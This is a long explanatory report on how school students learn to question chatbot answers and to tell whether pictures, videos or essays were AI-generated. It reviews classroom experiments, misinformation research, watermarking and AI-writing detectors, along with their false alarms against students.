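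The main reason was that people who saw correct advice contradicting their own view adopted it only 34% of the time. They were better at resisting wrong advice, but the AI was right in 77% of cases, so sticking to their own view caused more errors than it prevented. Students could copy the method by writing down their own verdict before opening the chatbot, then asking a classmate to decide if the two disagree. This depends on students knowing something about the question. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, separate judgements sometimes did worse than AI advice with explanations. When neither student knows the subject, consulting a source is more useful than asking a classmate to decide.

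The student also has to open that source and decide whether it is good enough. Caulfield asked AI Mode whether a bowling company was bad for league play. According to the answer, one busy Saturday could bring in about $60,000, more than a league earned in a year. Many of the citations were to Reddit. Caulfield would let someone who was just curious stop there, but would trace the figure before sharing it, and putting it in a student essay counts as sharing it.

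Anything the student adds afterwards also needs checking. At the end of the Wright brothers example, Caulfield remarked that the US president flies into Langley Air Force Base, which is named after Langley. A reader pointed out in the comments that the president uses Andrews.

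## Classroom experiments in questioning a chatbot

Researchers in Estonia, France, East Asia and Romania have taught school students about chatbots and then tested the students. The teaching ranged from about four minutes of reading to a five-lesson course, and each team measured something different. No team measured whether students checked an answer against an outside source, so the results cover how students treat a chatbot but not how well they use lateral reading or source tracing.

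### Four minutes of reading in Estonia

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. A randomly assigned group, 19 students in the final sample, also read how a language model predicts the next word, how to write a clear prompt (the instruction a user types) and where ChatGPT goes wrong. The longer text included screenshots of mistakes, one of which described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. It ended by advising students to ask a question several times, ask for the reasoning and verify facts elsewhere. On average, students spent 4.3 minutes on the long version and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

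The students then worked through eight puzzles for grades 7 and 8 from the Kangaroo mathematics competition. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four and wrong for the other four. Students decided whether to use that solution and, if not, chose from four other answers.

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were easy to spot. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, its working gave one object a weight of −200 grams. A student can reject that without solving the puzzle, but 19 of the 36 students accepted the answer. Another puzzle gave the ages of four people as 3, 8, 12 and 14, and 21 students accepted ChatGPT's answer even though its solution partway through used an age of 6 for one of them.

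Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% among those who had read the short one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.025). The longer text therefore did not clearly reduce over-reliance, and it nearly doubled under-reliance. Students with the short text accepted right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the gap was only about 14 points for those with the longer text. Students with the longer text may therefore have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although 36 students are too few to establish that.

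The students may simply have come to trust all of ChatGPT's answers a little less. Puppart and Aru doubt that such a general aversion explains the result, because it should also have reduced over-reliance, but their sample is too small to rule it out. Acceptance of right answers fell by 18 points. An equal fall for wrong answers is well within the 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance, which, calculated from their figures, runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13.

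The comparison is also not quite random, because the researchers excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. This removed the most careless readers from one group but not from the other, which had no such text. Only ten of the 72 invited schools took part, so the students may not be typical.

Taking more time did not clearly help students tell right solutions from wrong ones. Students who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a rank correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But those who spent longer on the right solutions also rejected more of them (0.35), so slower decisions went with more doubt in both cases. The longer text did not slow students down, since both groups took about a minute and a half per decision.

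Students also usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. They rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times. Picking at random from the four remaining options would have produced about 17 right answers.

An earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel, which Puppart and Aru cite, had a better result with a five-minute text, which reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated AI systems used in earlier experiments differently from ChatGPT, which would make those results a poor guide to schools. One text may also have been better than the other.

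### A workshop in France

A French team first studied how students use a chatbot without being taught how. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 students aged 14 and 15 six science problems to solve with ChatGPT. The problems were on paper, so students couldn't paste them into the chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt, which was either specific and complete or vague and missing important information. For example, if the problem were why a particular pond turned green after a farmer spread fertiliser nearby, a vague prompt would ask only why ponds turn green.

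Students judged the suggested prompt, used it or wrote their own, and rated each answer they got. Their ability to tell good prompts from poor ones was indistinguishable from guessing (*d′* = 0.19). They gave passing ratings to 71% of the answers that the researchers considered shallow and 76% of the better ones. A passing rating included the middle option, "general" or "incomplete", so students may have been less impressed by the shallow answers than the 71% suggests. Even so, only 14 of the 63 students asked a follow-up question during the session.

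When students judged a suggested prompt to be poor, they still used it 76% of the time. Writing their own would not have helped much, since students' own prompts produced a good answer in 39% of cases, compared with 31% for the poor suggestions and 84% for the good ones. Teachers who tell students to write better prompts therefore also need to show them what a better prompt contains.

Several of the same researchers then designed a two-hour workshop, described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). Students learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. They discussed common problems in chatbot answers as a class, then worked through a series of prompts in small groups. For each prompt, they predicted whether it would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the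 prompt or asked a further question if necessary. None of the practice tasks came from the science problems in the later test.

The test took place two days later and used the same pool of problems as the first study. The final sample was 116 students aged 13 to 15 from one middle school, of whom 76 had taken the workshop and 40 had not. The school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop, so this was a quasi-experiment.

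| | Without the workshop | With the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score, of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The clearest result is the rise in follow-up questions, at 0.8 standard deviations, and the extra questions seem to have been useful. Among workshop students who had accepted poor prompts, those who asked more follow-up questions wrote better final answers, but the other students showed no such benefit. Students without the workshop scored about 4.3 points lower when they rejected a good prompt than when they used one. Workshop students showed no such loss, so they may have learned what a replacement prompt needed to include.

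The evidence that the workshop made students better at recognising a poor prompt is weaker. Students who attended had higher sensitivity than the other group (*d′* of 0.53 compared with 0.28), but the difference could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped students act on problems they had noticed. That fits the earlier study, in which students knowingly used poor prompts, but the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

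The groups' scores differed by just over one point, and both groups did only moderately well with a chatbot available throughout. Absences may explain some of the difference, because the final sample excluded another 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, their absence would have raised the workshop group's average. The researchers also had no measure of how good the students were at science beforehand.

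The workshop did not teach students to check facts against outside sources, and the test did not measure whether they did. Clerc and colleagues say this was beyond the scope of their study. The poor prompts mostly led to generic or incomplete answers, and a follow-up question is a sensible response to those. It is a much weaker response to an invented date, because the student gets more text from the same system that made the mistake. A school could double the number of follow-up questions, as this workshop did, and still have students who never consult another source.

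### Practice in writing prompts

*Learning to Use AI for Learning* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents an online module that teaches "prompting literacy", which includes knowing when AI can help with learning and how to ask for that help. Students write prompts for three imagined situations, such as preparing for a quiz the next day. After each attempt, they see the chatbot's answer and can ask a second AI system to grade the prompt and explain the grade.

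In June 2024, 111 students in six secondary school classes in East Asia used the module. The grading system agreed with human graders on about 92% of its verdicts, but it wrongly marked one prompt about the water cycle as irrelevant to the topic because the student had asked for an answer in Sanskrit. The teachers were told to warn students that the system might be wrong.

The students' confidence rose by about 10% after the activity, but their average score on a six-question test was 4.4 both before and after. Xiao and colleagues attribute the unchanged average to a ceiling effect, meaning that the test was too easy for scores to improve much. Students could already recognise a good prompt in a multiple-choice question but were much worse at writing one. The share who included any background information rose from 4% in their first prompt to 11% in their third, which was the only significant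 improvement among the four features the researchers compared. On the mathematics homework task, more than a third still asked the chatbot directly for a solution.

A second round in five more classes tested new true-or-false and open questions, which separated stronger from weaker students better than the multiple-choice questions had. This helps test designers, but it doesn't show whether the module works. Neither round included an untaught comparison group, and the module didn't ask students to check whether an answer was true. A well-written prompt can reduce the risk of a vague answer, but the student still has to check that the answer is right.

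The result also raises doubts about how much practice helps. Students in East Asia practised the exact skill that the researchers measured and received immediate feedback, but they barely changed in the feature where they were weakest. Three attempts may have been too few, as Xiao and colleagues suggest. Many students also had more basic difficulties, and 22 mentioned problems such as slow typing.

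### Five lessons in Romania

*Fostering Critical Thinking Toward AI-Generated Content in Middle School Students* (Ignat, 2026) describes the longest of the courses, in which seventh-graders in Arad, Romania, had one 50-minute lesson a week for five weeks. The course drew partly on psychological inoculation, in which people see a weakened example of a manipulation technique and learn how it works, in the hope that they will recognise it later. Students studied techniques such as false dichotomies and invented sources, analysed manipulated AI-generated material, and wrote counter-arguments in pairs. They also spent a lesson looking for signs of AI in text and images, such as repetitive sentences and anatomical errors.

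Ignat assessed students in two ways before and after the course. The first was a questionnaire with 20 statements about how students think and behave, scored from 20 to 100. The taught group's average rose from 54.3 to 68.9, while the untaught group's barely changed, from 53.8 to 54.6. In the second, students sorted ten texts and images into AI-generated and human-made. The taught group's accuracy rose from 51% to 69%, while the untaught group's stayed at about 51%.

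Those are large gains for just over four hours of teaching, but the article is inconsistent about how many students took part. In several places it gives the number as 275, with 138 in the taught class and 137 in the other. Elsewhere it gives 80, and its table of participants lists 21 girls and 19 boys in each group. The averages and spreads that Ignat reports also fit 80 students, because 40 in each group would give a *t* value of 8.1 for the questionnaire, the same as in the article, while 275 students would give about 15. It seems safest to treat this as a study of 80 students.

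The study had only one taught class and one untaught class, a more basic problem that even 275 students would not solve. Anything else that differed between the classes, such as the teacher or the mood, could have contributed to the difference in results. The untaught class also had no extra activity, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the lessons' content from the effect of the attention that came with them.

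One strength of the sorting task is that half of its ten items were AI-generated, so a student who had merely become more suspicious and labelled everything as AI would have scored 50%. The taught students must have learned to distinguish some of the items. But the task measured whether they could tell AI-generated content from human-made content, not whether they could tell true from false. The students had also practised this kind of sorting in class, and they took the test immediately after the course.

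### What students report about themselves

These studies give schools little reason to trust questionnaires as a cheap way to evaluate a lesson. In Clerc and colleagues' study, students' scores on the science problems had almost no correlation with their answers about their attitudes to AI and experience with it (*r* = 0.01), or about how well they monitor and control their own thinking (*r* = 0.04). Neither questionnaire reliably predicted which students would reject a poor prompt or ask a follow-up question. With 116 students, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.2, but even that would be too weak for judging an individual student.

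The earlier French study did find that students with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at distinguishing good prompts from poor ones (*r* = −0.49), while those who reported better control over their own learning did somewhat better (*r* = 0.30). Students who said they were confident about the topic of a problem were worse at judging the answers. A school that used enthusiasm or confidence to identify skilled students would therefore have tended to pick the weaker ones. The two studies used versions of the same AI questionnaire, which nobody has formally validated for this age group, so their results may differ more because of the questionnaire than because of the students.

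In Estonia, students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but their decisions about its answers were no better. They did not feel significantly better informed about its limitations, although much of the text covered them. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about those limitations. If so, a lack of information was not the main reason they accepted wrong answers, and more information would probably not help.

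Ignat, by contrast, reports a fairly strong correlation (0.58) between the questionnaire and the sorting task after the course, and takes it as a sign that both measure the same ability. But that correlation pools taught and untaught students. The taught students scored much higher on both measures, which would produce a correlation of about 0.43 even if the two were unrelated within each class. Removing the difference between the classes leaves a correlation of roughly 0.26.

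As in many evaluations of this sort, students' answers to the Romanian questionnaire may also not match their behavior. One statement concerns checking a chatbot's information against other sources before using it for school. After five lessons on being critical of AI, students know which answer the teacher hopes for, and even those who agree sincerely may still copy the chatbot's answer. Ignat cites a meta-analysis by Cho and colleagues of 40 years of media literacy teaching, which found clearer effects on what people know and think than on what they do.

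### Why practice might do more than a warning

Students who read that ChatGPT makes mistakes still don't know which of its answers are wrong. They can apply this information directly only by trusting every answer a little less, which changes their response bias but not their discernment, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To improve discernment, they also need a way to check answers, such as looking for any object with a negative weight in a solution.

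Practice can show students whether their judgement was correct. In the French workshop, a group that expected a prompt to work could run it, read a useless answer and work out what was missing. The exercise also linked a problem to something students could do about it. A student who has already asked a chatbot for missing details several times is more likely to do so again when the next answer is vague.

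The acceptance rates from Estonia and France fit this explanation.

| What students could accept | Group | Good ones accepted | Poor or wrong ones accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's solutions (Estonia) | Short text | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25 points |
| ChatGPT's solutions (Estonia) | Text with warnings | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14 points |
| Suggested prompts (France) | No workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 13 points |
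| Suggested prompts (France) | Workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 23 points |

Acceptance fell mostly for right answers after the warning and mostly for poor prompts after the workshop, but the statistical evidence for both changes in the last column is weak. In France, the workshop's effect was not significantly larger for poor prompts than for good ones (*p* = 0.23).

The two experiments also differed in most other ways. The Estonians were 18, read for four minutes and judged whether answers were correct. The French students were 13 to 15, spent two hours in a workshop and judged whether prompts were adequate. The workshop combined practice with its own warnings about fluent answers.

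The advice was easier to follow in the French experiment than in the Estonian one. The Estonian text recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times and asking for its reasoning, but the test used screenshots, so students couldn't ask anything. The French test let students ask as many questions as they liked and recorded whether they did. Perhaps the Estonian students would also have asked more questions if they had had a chatbot to use.

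### Whether such lessons only raise doubt

Misinformation researchers encountered the same difficulty before chatbots became common. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw social media posts containing a fact-check, tips on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, then rated several true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of these posts reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. In Hong Kong, most effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

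The researchers had also written revised versions of each post. For media literacy, they replaced the usual tips on spotting fake news with tips on recognising biased and balanced reporting, which they expected to cause less general doubt. The new tips did no better. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. Meta, the owner of Facebook, helped to fund the work, as Hoes and colleagues disclosed in an *Author Correction* (2024), but the results are unfavourable to the kind of tips that Facebook itself has published.

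A brief look at a social media post is closer to the Estonian text than to a course of lessons, so these results don't show that a longer course would have the same drawback. The evidence on psychological inoculation, which the Romanian course used, is more extensive but disputed. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the dispute began over studies in which researchers had reported that people identified more false stories after an inoculation game. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed several of those studies, including the true stories, and concluded that the games had made people more sceptical of news in general and no better at telling true from false.

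Proponents of inoculation then analysed a much larger set of their experiments. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It is the best evidence so far that this kind of teaching can help people distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Both games and videos had this effect.

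Stafford finds the analysis impressive but points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If their false stories all had unrealistically obvious giveaways, people could learn to recognise those without getting better at judging real news, and more experiments of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Similarly, students who practise on chatbot answers with glaring errors may learn to spot only that kind of error, which is becoming rarer. Stafford also counts Hoes and colleagues' results as independent evidence against inoculation, but Hoes and colleagues tested tips, fact-checks and news coverage, so their results don't directly contradict Simchon and colleagues.

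Sacha Altay and Jan Pfänder are working on a broader meta-analysis that uses individual participant data to separate sensitivity from response bias. It includes methods other than inoculation, such as warning labels and media literacy tips. By June 2025, they had collected 13 experiments with nearly 19,000 participants, according to their slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025). They concluded that it was "not (yet) clear" whether such methods help people discriminate better or just make them more sceptical. Only four of the experiments tested media literacy, so this interim result is weak evidence of how lessons affect students.

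Some of the scepticism in these studies may come from how researchers test for it. The American Psychological Association notes in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) that the mix of true and false items in a study can make people more sceptical. This could have affected the Estonian students, since half of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong and anyone who noticed several errors had good reason to doubt the rest. But both groups saw the same puzzles, so the mix alone can't explain why the group with the longer text rejected more correct answers.

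How much a general rise in doubt matters depends on how skeptical people already are. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people were good at telling true news from false. When they were wrong, they more often doubted a true story than believed a false one. A lesson that only adds suspicion makes people doubt true stories even more often. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to improve people's acceptance of true news than their rejection of false news.

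With only the short introduction, the Estonian students, by contrast, accepted more than half of the wrong answers and rejected fewer than a fifth of the right ones. More doubt might have helped if they had applied it to the wrong answers. It is still hard to say whether students in general trust chatbots too much, because the puzzles deliberately included convincing mistakes and a student's trust may vary a lot between a mathematics puzzle and a history question.

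### What a better trial would need

The Estonian trial, with groups of 19 and 17 students, could reliably detect only very large effects. It would have at least an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true difference were about 0.95 standard deviations or more. It would usually miss an effect of 0.42, the average that Fendt and colleagues found for lessons on judging sources. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall in over-reliance, researchers would need about 130 students in each group, assuming that they assign students individually and that scores vary as much as they did in Estonia.

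A larger experiment would not be enough on its own to show whether practice does more than a warning. Researchers would also have to spend the same amount of time teaching each, and give the same test to both groups and to a third group that had no lesson. The test would need to include both right and wrong answers from a chatbot, with some of the mistakes obvious and others not. Students would also need to be free to question the chatbot and search the web, while the researchers recorded which pages they opened. Otherwise a student who carefully checked an answer would get the same mark as one who guessed correctly.

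## Telling whether a picture, video or text was made by AI

Ignat's students in Romania spent one of their five lessons looking for signs of AI in texts and images, and teachers can find many similar exercises. In one from Edutopia's *5 Ways to Build Critical Literacy in the Age of AI* (2025), the teacher shows two short clips, one authentic and one AI-generated. Students look for unnatural lighting, lips that don't match the speech, inconsistent shadows and warped backgrounds, then learn to use verification tools. Share My Lesson's *Truth, Tricks, and AI* (October 2026), a lesson for grades 6 to 12, also covers visual glitches.

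Looking for glitches is surface inspection. At best it tells students what made a clip, not whether the clip's message is true.

### How well people see the difference

People's accuracy at spotting AI-generated pictures depends heavily on which pictures they see. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,667 adults on portraits shown one at a time, half of which were real. They were right 85% of the time, but accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 deliberately difficult pictures. The 165 users averaged 54% and improved little when they tried again.

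Neither number applies to online pictures in general, because Pavão chose hard cases, and Kim and colleagues used clean portraits and image generators from July 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

There is less evidence about young people. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study by Langer and colleagues in which children aged six to ten were significantly less accurate than adults. In *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, a 2023 study of videos about climate change, middle school students correctly identified authentic videos 50% of the time, compared with 66% for university students. Some of the other answers were "cannot tell", so the middle school students judged fewer than half of the real videos to be fake. Even so, they often failed to recognise real footage, and better AI won't make that easier.

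The classroom exercise also tells students that one clip is fake, a hint they won't have at home. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* tested how much such a hint matters. Without a warning, people who saw one deepfake among five videos were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only authentic ones. When researchers warned people that at least one video was fake, 21.6% flagged only the deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one video, which means they wrongly flagged at least one genuine video.

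### What training adds

The most encouraging trial took place outside schools. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US government analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute training session, and then judged 40 more. In the session, an expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, pointed out flaws such as impossible hands, garbled lettering and shadows that fell the wrong way, and warned them not to rely on any single clue.

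After the training, the analysts' accuracy rose from 72% to about 81%. Most of the gain came from real images, on which they improved by about 14 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from less than one point to almost 28. The training seems to have made the analysts less suspicious of real images.

Half of the analysts saw the two sets of images in the opposite order, so an easier second set can't explain the improvement. Practice might explain some of it, because everyone had judged 40 images before the second test and there was no untrained group to compare them with. The second test followed immediately, so it didn't measure whether the improvement lasted. Teenagers may also respond differently from professionals who assess evidence.

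Earlier training often made people worse at recognising real images. Kamali and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which people became almost 20 points better at recognising AI-generated faces but five points worse at recognising real ones. They also cite a study by Bray and colleagues in which written checklists without examples or feedback made no significant difference. But *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* reports a benefit from about 200 words of illustrated tips, so even short instruction can help if it shows people what to look for.

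### Why a list of glitches goes out of date

A list of common glitches in AI-generated images can go out of date because developers work to remove them. Garbled lettering was once a good clue, for example, but current generators can usually produce a legible shop sign.

Suppose that odd-looking hands appear in 40 of every 100 AI-generated pictures and in five of every 100 photographs, because fingers may be blurred or hidden. A student who sees 100 of each and rejects every picture with odd hands will reject 45, of which 40 are fake. If newer software produces odd hands in only five of every 100 pictures, the student will reject five fakes and five real photographs, and accept the other 95 fakes. The rule will then be no better than guessing, and the student will not be able to tell from the pictures that it has stopped working.

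Newer image generators don't always make fewer mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' images, the newer of two face generators left more obvious flaws than the older one. Different programs also make different mistakes, so even an up-to-date list of flaws may not match the picture a student is checking.

Some clues were never very reliable. A crisp foreground with a blurry background, which one of the illustrated tips treated as suspicious, is also common in real photographs, because portrait photographers blur backgrounds on purpose and many phones do it automatically. A student who followed this tip strictly would reject many real school photographs.

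Everyday experience doesn't correct these habits, because people usually notice only the bad fakes. A student who has spotted ten clumsy AI videos may feel skilled without knowing how many good ones they missed. *What you see is not what you get anymore* suggests that even people with more expertise may be overconfident about recognising AI-generated images.

### Leaving the picture

Students can instead find out where a picture came from. In a reverse image search, they upload the picture to a search engine, which looks for copies and similar pictures online. PBS's *Daily News Lesson* (2026) recommends this for seeing where an image has appeared before and whether someone has altered it. Students can then trace the source by looking for the earliest posting, and use lateral reading to find out who was behind it. These steps work the same way however realistic the picture is, but they depend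 on public posts, and a deepfake of a classmate in a private chat may not have been posted publicly.

The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, combines both approaches in its video series *Two Truths and AI*. Each episode shows two authentic short videos and one AI-generated one on a theme such as cats, robots or sea creatures. The host, fact-checker Dan Evon, collects clips that look real but might be fake, then finds authentic ones to go with them, according to Minichiello (2026) in *The Sift*. He also uses real videos that seemed suspicious at first. The format is a better exercise than a collection of fakes because a student who calls everything fake will get two out of three clips wrong.

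The News Literacy Project's *Stumping a savvy audience with 2 Truths and AI* describes a February 2026 session in which Evon tried the quiz on a room of journalists, academics and civic leaders, who got every answer wrong. Random guessing would have got about a third right, so the clips must have been misleading as well as hard. That makes the quiz a poor measure of how well people judge ordinary videos. Evon concluded that spotting fakes by eye is "basically a guessing game" and that people need to look at the source, evidence and context. The organisation's classroom slides make the same point, although the series still offers tips on visual clues.

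### A damaged bridge in Lancaster

Kamali and colleagues recount that after a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated picture of Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, halted trains until it could inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services.

Suppose a student sees the picture the next morning and checks it against a list of glitches, enlarging it to study the stonework, shadows and railings. A crooked railing could be a mistake by the software, but an earthquake could also have bent it. If the picture has passed through several apps, compression may have smeared the details and made a real photograph look odd. Finding no glitches wouldn't prove the picture is real either, since a good fake may have none.

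The student then tries a reverse image search. If the picture were an old photograph of some other bridge, the search might find the original. Because the picture is new, the search will probably find only recent copies. The student can look for the earliest copy and check whether the account that posted it usually posts from Lancaster, names a photographer, or has a second picture from another angle. A real collapse in a city would normally produce many pictures by different people.

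Next, the student searches for the bridge's name and "earthquake", looking for local news and a statement from Network Rail. The inspection result would show whether the bridge was damaged. Proof that AI made the picture wouldn't, because someone can make a fake picture of a bridge that really is damaged.

This method is weakest in the first hour, when reporters and engineers may not have arrived yet, so a lack of news means little. A student can wait before sharing the picture, but Network Rail had to act at once because sending a train over a broken bridge would have been far worse than delaying 32 trains.

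Students don't always check content they doubt. For *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Keyrouz (2026) surveyed 36 Lebanese students and interviewed four. All 36 said that in the previous three months they had seen material they thought might be untrue, altered or made by AI. When asked what they usually did about suspicious content, 64% said they ignored it and 17% said they reported it. Some could describe ways to check a post, but interviewees also expressed uncertainty about what to trust and whether reporting did any good.

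Ignoring a dubious video is sensible when it's trivial, but a student who scrolls past a real and important one never finds out that it was real. The survey is too small to represent Lebanese students, and nobody confirmed that the suspected content was fake. Still, it suggests that Keyrouz is right to recommend verification practice with real examples, since these students were already suspicious enough.

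### Marks of origin

Some files carry evidence of how they were made. One kind is a signed record attached to the file, usually in the C2PA format, named after the industry coalition that developed it. Software can use the signature to detect tampering with the record. The other kind is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the picture or sound itself that the right software can detect. Google's watermark is called SynthID, and OpenAI now uses it too.

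Students can check for SynthID by giving a picture to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asking whether AI made it. OpenAI, Meta and TikTok also have public checkers, and a summer 2026 guide from the European Broadcasting Union describes them and their limits (EBU, 2026). Each checker mainly recognises content from its own company's tools. A mark is strong evidence that AI generated or altered the picture. If the checker finds nothing, the picture may be real, may come from another company's software, or may have lost its mark.

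Marks get lost easily. An app may strip the attached record when someone uploads a file. Watermarks survive more changes, but heavy compression or editing can destroy them, and the EBU's testers found that SynthID's checker missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. Reuters found in July that Meta's checker failed on some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

Platforms also fail to read marks that are still there. In March 2026, the publication Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, some pictures from Meta's AI were labelled on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube. Those three platforms weren't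 reading the field in which Meta records that AI made the picture. So a student who treats an unlabelled picture as real will often be wrong.

The law has become stricter since that audit. The European Union's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December for systems already on the market (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations*, 2026). Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish a deepfake must also tell viewers that it is AI-generated. A California law that also took effect on 2 August requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector.

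Early compliance was poor. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies in August and found no dedicated public detector at seven. Only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised every test image from its own company's tool. Marks should become more common now that the December deadline has passed, but anyone who wants to deceive can still choose software that doesn't add them.

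When a student asks a chatbot whether a picture was made by AI, the chatbot may check for a watermark or judge the picture by its appearance. Kim and colleagues tested the second method by giving 19 AI models the portraits that people had judged. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, better than people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI-generated portrait but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated, so its overall score was about the same as that of people in their twenties. Across all the models, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once when the researchers varied the example pictures. A student should therefore ask the chatbot whether it found a watermark or is only judging by appearance.

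### AI-written schoolwork

Teachers also have trouble telling AI-written essays from students' own. In an early test by Cox, Heyman and colleagues, 69 high school teachers saw pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. They identified the chatbot's essay 70% of the time, and students did so 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Teachers who felt confident were no more accurate. Good student essays were especially hard to tell from ChatGPT's, so students who write well may be most at risk of a false accusation.

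Teachers marking homework have to judge each text without a matching one to compare it with. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers could not identify ChatGPT's texts among student essays, and both groups were overconfident. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* reports that 60 trainee teachers in a more recent study by Šindlerová and colleagues got 49.9% right on essays written to resemble the work of 17-year-olds. Practice may help, since *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that Czech speakers improved when they got immediate feedback. As with pictures, what they learned may not apply to text from newer models.

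Many schools use software instead. In a 2025 survey, 43% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they regularly used AI detectors (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages written by people before ChatGPT existed and on passages written by three recent AI models.

| Detector | Human writing flagged as AI | AI writing missed, simple prompt | AI writing missed, prompt to imitate an author |
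|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

These are good results, and much better than the false-positive rates of up to 50% that Fortune quotes from a study of 14 tools. But the human passages came from established authors, not from teenagers or people writing in a second language. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction, where it flagged about 10% of human passages. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about three stories in a class of 30 students who had all written their own.

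A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.6%, which would mean 60 false alarms in a district that checked 10,000 honest essays. The detectors are also easier to evade than the results with simple prompts suggest. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found that a small change to the language model made the commercial detectors they tested almost useless, and they advise against using such tools to decide misconduct cases.

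Teachers sometimes wrongly accuse students of using AI, although it is hard to know how often. In a Common Sense survey reported in Education Week (2024), about 10% of American teenagers said a teacher had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated, including 20% of Black teenagers and 7% of white teenagers. These are the students' own accounts, and some may have used AI, but dishonesty is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

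NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes how a teacher lowered Ailsa Ostovitz's grade after a detector flagged her assignment about music. Ostovitz denied using AI and asked the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher did not reply and later said they had not seen the message. Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, warns that its result should not be the only basis for action against a student.

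Ostovitz now runs every homework assignment through several detectors before handing it in. Each additional detector adds another chance of a false alarm, so an honest student may rewrite good sentences because a detector flagged them. A teacher who doubts that a student wrote an assignment can learn more by looking at earlier drafts and asking the student to explain the argument, preferably before changing the grade.

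## Preparing teachers, and checking what teachers make with AI

The Charleston County School District in South Carolina, which has 50,000 students, is training its teachers and students in AI literacy during the 2026–27 school year. Gecker and Bynum (2026), in *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI*, report that the district first drew up an AI policy with AI for Education, an organisation that helps schools write policies and train staff. In focus groups, the district learned that students were using AI everywhere but without guidance, and that both teachers and students wanted clear rules and instruction.

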